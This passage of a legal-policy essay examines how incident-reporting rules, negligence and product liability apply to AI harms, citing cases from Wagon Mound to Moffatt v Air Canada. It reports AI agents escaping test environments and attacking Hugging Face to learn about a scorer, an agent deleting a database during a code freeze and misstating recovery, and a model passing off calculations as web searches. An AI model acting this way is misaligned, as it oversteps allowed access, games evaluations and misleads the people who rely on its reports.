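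The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply because the attacks took place during internal tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this kind of incident. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official took the view that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. That view has reasonable support in the text, since Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. It is also hard to argue that an agent was confined to a laboratory when it had reached somebody else's live website.

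The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers. Some earlier articles had already described an "investigation", but the Commission had not announced one, and a request for information does not establish a breach.

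### One system and one event

Asking how many incidents occurred makes sense only if incidents can be counted. The average agent on the wiki made fewer than five changes over the 52 days. Someone who assessed each change separately would find a few lines of text on an obscure site and nothing to report. The case is interesting only because thousands of agents wrote to each other for weeks.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz made this objection in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), months before anyone heard about the wiki. They argue that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes that one system causes one event, and so leaves out harm from systems that react to each other, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. In another of their examples, the pricing programs of German petrol stations responded to one another and prices rose, although nobody had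 agreed to raise them. No single program malfunctioned, so it is unclear which provider would report what.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also describe a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group divided the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks, which Claude carried out without the context of the whole attack. They think such a series of tasks would not clearly be a reportable incident under the draft.

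The objection is right about the wording. Article 3(49) refers to "an AI system", and California counts only the damage from "a single incident" towards its catastrophic risks. The OECD's definition is better because it covers "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events". But new wording would not cover all the examples. Petrol pricing isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, and a slightly higher petrol price is not one of the four results, so providers of pricing systems still wouldn't have to report it. Claude is a general-purpose model, so the attack that Anthropic disclosed would fall under Article 55, not Article 73.

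Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to have a way to report incidents. The wiki case supports this proposal, because the people who noticed the agents had no duty to report, and OpenAI, which did, may have filed late or not at all. California already requires its Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public.

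### The case for a narrow threshold

Legislators don't require companies to report every near miss and small harm, even though these can be useful warnings, partly because there would be too many reports. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's replayed coding tasks as severe misalignment. If that rate held in use and every such action were reportable, a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day would send about 630 reports a day. The AI Office could not investigate them, and its staff would soon treat them as routine, as OpenAI's responders did with an alert from a hacking test.

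A wide reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI replays its own employees' coding sessions and publishes what it finds, and Anthropic searched its own test runs for break-ins. If every discovery triggered a reporting deadline and exposed them to a fine, their lawyers might recommend searching less. A narrow duty creates the same incentive only for the worst events, which are harder to overlook.

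*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found many proposals with conflicting designs and aims, but no comprehensive analysis of when a particular design is appropriate, so legislators have little research to help them choose one. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI.

Aviation has two levels of reporting. The compulsory rules cover accidents and a short list of dangerous incidents. For lesser events, pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The Code of Practice partly resembles this arrangement, because developers report serious incidents and use near misses to revise their own plans. However,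 a developer may never share its near misses outside the company, whereas pilots can learn from those at other airlines.

The European threshold also doesn't give companies the certainty that a narrow threshold is supposed to provide. Lawyers disagree about whether it covered the most widely discussed AI incident of 2026. NHTSA's threshold is much wider, and a damaged bumper can be enough to require a report, but a company can apply it by checking whether the system was on and what the repair will cost. A similarly simple rule for AI agents might require a report whenever an agent gains access to another organisation's computers without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident without asking anyone what "serious" means, and could have left out most of the 630 daily reports.

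## When the law treats a failure as foreseeable

A regulator can require a report whether or not anyone expected the event. Courts that decide who pays for the harm usually do have to ask what people could have expected, at least when the injured person sues for *negligence*. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her loss. She must also show that the loss was *foreseeable*, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have anticipated harm of that kind. If the customer with the overdraft sued the shop for her bank fee, the engineer's memo about wrong refunds would help her, although it doesn't mention her or her bank. (She might fail for another reason, because courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.)

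### The kind of harm and how it came about

*Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) is usually called *The Wagon Mound*, after a ship that leaked furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. But the oil had also clogged the wharf's slipways, which was foreseeable, and under an English precedent from 1921 a careless party had to pay for all the direct consequences, even unforeseeable ones. The Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, rejected that rule. It warned that "after the event even a fool is wise", and held that a careless party is liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

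Five years later the same court heard a second claim over the same fire, from the owners of two damaged ships, and this time the claimants won. They had persuaded the trial judge that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. The wharf's owners had a good reason not to argue this in the first case, because their own welders had gone on working near the oil. If the fire was foreseeable, they had been careless too. Whether a court finds a failure foreseeable therefore depends partly on what the parties choose to prove.

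In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and he suffered terrible burns. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them, and it didn't matter that his were worse than anyone would have expected. Lord Reid described the lamp as a known source of danger that had behaved in an unpredictable way.

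So a claimant usually has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the particular instance. But courts have no fixed rule for how broadly to describe a kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, an English case from 1963, a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and the worker lost. That distinction is hard to reconcile with treating an explosion as the same kind of accident as a fire.

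Lawyers will have the same argument about AI. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to describe the exact chain of events. In the Replit case, a claimant would say that an agent with access to a live database might delete data. The company could answer that nobody expected the agent to delete data during a code freeze and then give wrong information about recovering it. After *Hughes*, the general description should usually win, though American courts differ from state to state.

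### How much care is reasonable

A harm can be foreseeable without anyone having been negligent, because some risks are too small or too expensive to remove. The best-known formula for deciding this comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand. In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose from a New York pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, since the barge's attendant had left the previous evening. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the barge breaking away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

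B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was so busy and barges were constantly being moved. The owner could therefore recover only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

A published failure rate can supply part of the probability. Suppose a software contractor uses GPT-6 Astra for 10,000 coding tasks a year on its clients' systems. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 replayed coding tasks for severely misaligned actions, so at the same rate the contractor should expect about 6.3 a year. Suppose also that one in 20 of these destroys work that a client must spend $50,000 to replace. The expected loss is then

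10,000 × (34 / 54,218) × (1 / 20) × $50,000 ≈ $15,700 a year

Backups that cost $5,000 a year and prevent 80% of the loss would save about $12,500, so the contractor would be negligent to do without them. Paying someone $60,000 a year to approve every action would cost more than the whole expected loss, so leaving this out would not be negligent. (Hand's formula compares the burden with the entire expected loss. For a precaution that prevents only part of it, the better comparison is with the amount it saves.)

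The contractor's lawyers could attack almost every number. OpenAI's own employees produced the published rate, and a flag from a monitor is not a confirmed loss. The one-in-20 figure is invented, though the backups would still be worth their cost if only one severe action in 50 did that much damage. When the precaution is cheap, a court can apply the formula without exact figures, and it never has to predict which client will suffer. For failures that have never appeared in a test, a court would have little more than an upper bound on P, such as the one given by the rule of three, and experts' estimates of P could differ by a factor of a thousand.

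### Behaviour that nobody programmed

Some legal writers have argued that this test might not cover AI systems that learn. Curtis Karnow, an American lawyer who later became a judge, argued this in 1996. He imagined air traffic control by programs that learn, adapt and combine with each other over networks, and thought nobody could foresee their failures or trace them to one responsible party. He proposed a registry that would certify such programs, collect premiums and compensate victims regardless of who was at fault.

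Scherer developed the argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). A program can search through far more options than a person can and lacks a person's habits of thought. One program for analysing breast cancer found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide to the patient's prospects than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to medical opinion. The behaviour of a system that keeps learning after its sale also depends on experiences its designers cannot control or predict. A court might treat these experiences as a *superseding cause*, a later event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. Scherer doesn't recommend this result, and warns that it could leave victims with no compensation. He also notes that designers often want their systems to find unexpected solutions, so even if they did not foresee a particular act, they intended the system to be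 able to act in ways they did not expect.

The argument about later experience applies less to most of today's language models, because developers fix the weights before release and change them only through updates. Developers can still say that they do not understand how a model reached a decision, and Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often do. But the Post Office lost its case even though it could not have explained in advance how paraffin vapour would explode under a street. Similarly, a developer may know very well that a model will sometimes invent a court decision without knowing why.

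Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, distinguishes two ways a system can be unpredictable. It can do its task in a way nobody foresaw, or it can do something outside the task. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake. The move was unpredictable in the first way, because the program was still playing Go. Overturning the board to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in the second way. Selbst argues that the AI products of the time were unpredictable only in the first way, since a diagnostic tool, for example, causes the harm one expects from wrong diagnoses.

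Selbst's answer was a good one in 2020, when he could write that every AI product on the market had a specific and limited purpose. It is less complete for general-purpose agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer had more or less gone outside their assigned task. Selbst foresaw the legal difficulty and suggested that once people know a system could do anything at all, a wider range of harm may become foreseeable. Published warnings should have the same effect. Since July 2026, a company would have trouble claiming that an escape from a test environment was a surprise.

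Other scholars also want courts to describe harm broadly. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that developers cannot fully foresee what their systems will do. According to Abungu, Herbosch still thinks a court can find negligence if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and Gabriel Weil takes a similar view of what counts as a legal cause.

Abungu would make the change earlier in the case, when a court decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty. In some states, judges examine the detailed facts for foreseeability at that stage and can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. He proposes that they instead accept that autonomous agents, as a category, may injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. Juries would still decide from the facts whether the developer had been careless and whether this had caused the injury.

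He justifies this by arguing that systems are unpredictable because developers choose performance over ease of understanding. That is only partly true. Nobody knows how to build an easily understood language model that is as capable as current ones, so developers can hardly have rejected one. But they do choose whether to release the model and what to connect it to, and for an agent that can switch on a stove, those choices are enough to support his conclusion.

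### Users who cannot recognise an error

Selbst is more worried about the people who use AI tools than about those who build them. A doctor has a duty to use her instruments with reasonable care. If an AI tool looks for patterns that no human can see, she may be unable to tell a brilliant recommendation from a wrong one, and being more careful won't help. She knows the tool makes errors, so the kind of harm is foreseeable, but to prevent it she would have to predict when a particular error will occur, which she cannot do.

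Suppose doctors misdiagnose 100 of every 1,000 patients, and 30 of those patients can sue because their doctors were careless. The doctors then adopt a tool that misdiagnoses only 50, and they follow it because it is more accurate than they are. Using the tool is clearly reasonable, so nobody was careless, and the 50 misdiagnosed patients may have no claim against their doctors. Selbst concludes that if using the tool was reasonable, a court must in practice hold the user liable for every error or for none, and he expects courts to choose none.

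Selbst's problem arises when checking an answer is as hard as producing it, which is not always the case. A doctor still has to reject obviously wrong advice, a lawyer who files an invented court decision could have looked it up, and the shop can compare every refund with the price paid. But even where people can check, they may stop doing so. Hospital software that warns about drug interactions can produce so many alerts that doctors ignore them. A court then has to decide whether reasonable care means the attention an ideal doctor would give or what a normal doctor can manage.

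### Liability without fault

Product liability avoids some of these questions because the injured person sues over a *defect* in the product and doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Foreseeability still plays some part, since many US courts judge a product's design by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer at an acceptable cost, a test close to Hand's formula.

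The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use.

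The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It would not help the customer with the overdraft, because her loss was only financial. It also would not cover the loss of Lemkin's database of business contacts, though it could cover the loss of family photographs that an agent erased.

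The directive rejects the argument that Scherer feared for systems that keep learning. Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after its sale affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A manufacturer that still controls the product, for instance through updates, also remains responsible for defects that appear later.

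However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. A company that fine-tunes a model in 2027 could hardly use this defence for emergent misalignment, which researchers described in 2025. The defence is harder to apply to a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. The company may be excused if the defect is the particular behaviour, but the defence would almost never succeed if the defect is the capacity for unexpected behaviour, which everybody already knows about. The preamble favours the second reading, but courts will have to settle the matter. Member states may also decide to abolish the defence.

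The EU's AI Act uses foreseeability for a different purpose, to set what companies must examine before they sell a system. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of the intended use and of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. So if bank staff are known to reject applicants on a credit score alone, the provider of the scoring software has to plan for it, even if its manual tells them to look at other evidence. These duties will not apply before December 2027. Once they do, a breach may also support a claim for damages, because under the new directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

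### How courts have dealt with AI so far

British Columbia's small-claims tribunal decided *Moffatt v Air Canada* in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. He did not have to show that anyone could have predicted this particular wrong answer. The decision does not bind other courts, but it fits *Hughes* well.

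*Benavides v Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury held Tesla one third responsible because of defective design and inadequate warnings. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, though Tesla could still appeal.

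Tesla had blamed the driver, who admitted his mistake, but inattention is a kind of misuse that a carmaker can foresee. In 2017, after the earlier Florida crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for, yet Autopilot still worked on the road where this crash happened. The jury could find both that the driver was careless and that the car was defective, and it assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver.

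The suits over chatbots have produced less law. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including negligence and product liability. Abungu cites the ruling as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the death was foreseeable. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this suit and several others, so no jury will decide whether her son's death was foreseeable.

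The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August, and seven more suits followed in November. In its reply to the Raines, OpenAI argued that any harm came at least partly from their son's misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable use". It noted that its terms forbid minors to use the product without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. By early 2026 no court had ruled on that defence.

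OpenAI's defence looks weak on foreseeability alone. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate came after Adam Raine's death, so it does not prove what OpenAI knew before, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could have expected some of them to be suicidal without it. OpenAI could argue more plausibly that its precautions were reasonable or that the chatbot did not cause the death.

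### Whether it is safer not to know

OpenAI's estimate will probably appear in later lawsuits, which raises the question of whether developers would be wiser not to measure such things. A forecast can prove that a company knew about a danger, and lawyers for the injured can usually demand internal documents. Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which American courts generally reserve for malice or conscious disregard of other people's safety. In a 2000 experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more heavily if it had weighed costs and benefits before leaving out a safety improvement, even though Hand's formula requires that calculation. A company lawyer who knows this might well advise an engineer not to write down that she expects five wrong refunds a day.

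Courts ask what a reasonable company should have known, so ignorance is a poor defence. In a leading American asbestos case, *Borel v Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that they had a duty to test their products. Testing is also a precaution, and replaying a few thousand old conversations is a small burden compared with a serious injury. Measurements can also help the defence. A developer who can show that a failure is rare, and that it fixed the common ones, has a stronger case under Hand's formula than one with no figures. Rane (2026) sets out questions for courts on whether an AI system's behaviour was foreseeable, and counts independent tests on a representative sample of actual uses as relevant evidence.

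Not knowing about a danger protects a company most when outsiders cannot discover the danger themselves. Chatbots are widely known to invent facts, so a developer gains almost no legal protection by not looking for this failure. But only OpenAI could have counted how often GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. If a company never counts such a failure, a claimant may struggle to prove that the company should have known how often it happened.

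Strict liability reduces this advantage, because a company that has to pay for the harm anyway saves money by finding the failure first. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1992 that, in theory, some versions of negligence also encourage people to learn about risks, provided courts do not excuse those who failed to find out. The European defence for undiscoverable defects, as written, meets this condition, because a company cannot use its own failure to look as an excuse. But in the United States, a company under strict liability still risks punitive damages, because a record of known failures can anger a jury.

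Legislators can also limit how the records are used in court. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. A similar rule for AI could cover failure rates that a developer sends to a regulator. It would make honest measurement less risky, but it could also deprive people like the Raines of the best evidence that a company knew what might happen. A narrower rule could let claimants use the figures to prove that a harm was foreseeable, but let them use the figures to seek punitive damages only if the company had ignored what it found.
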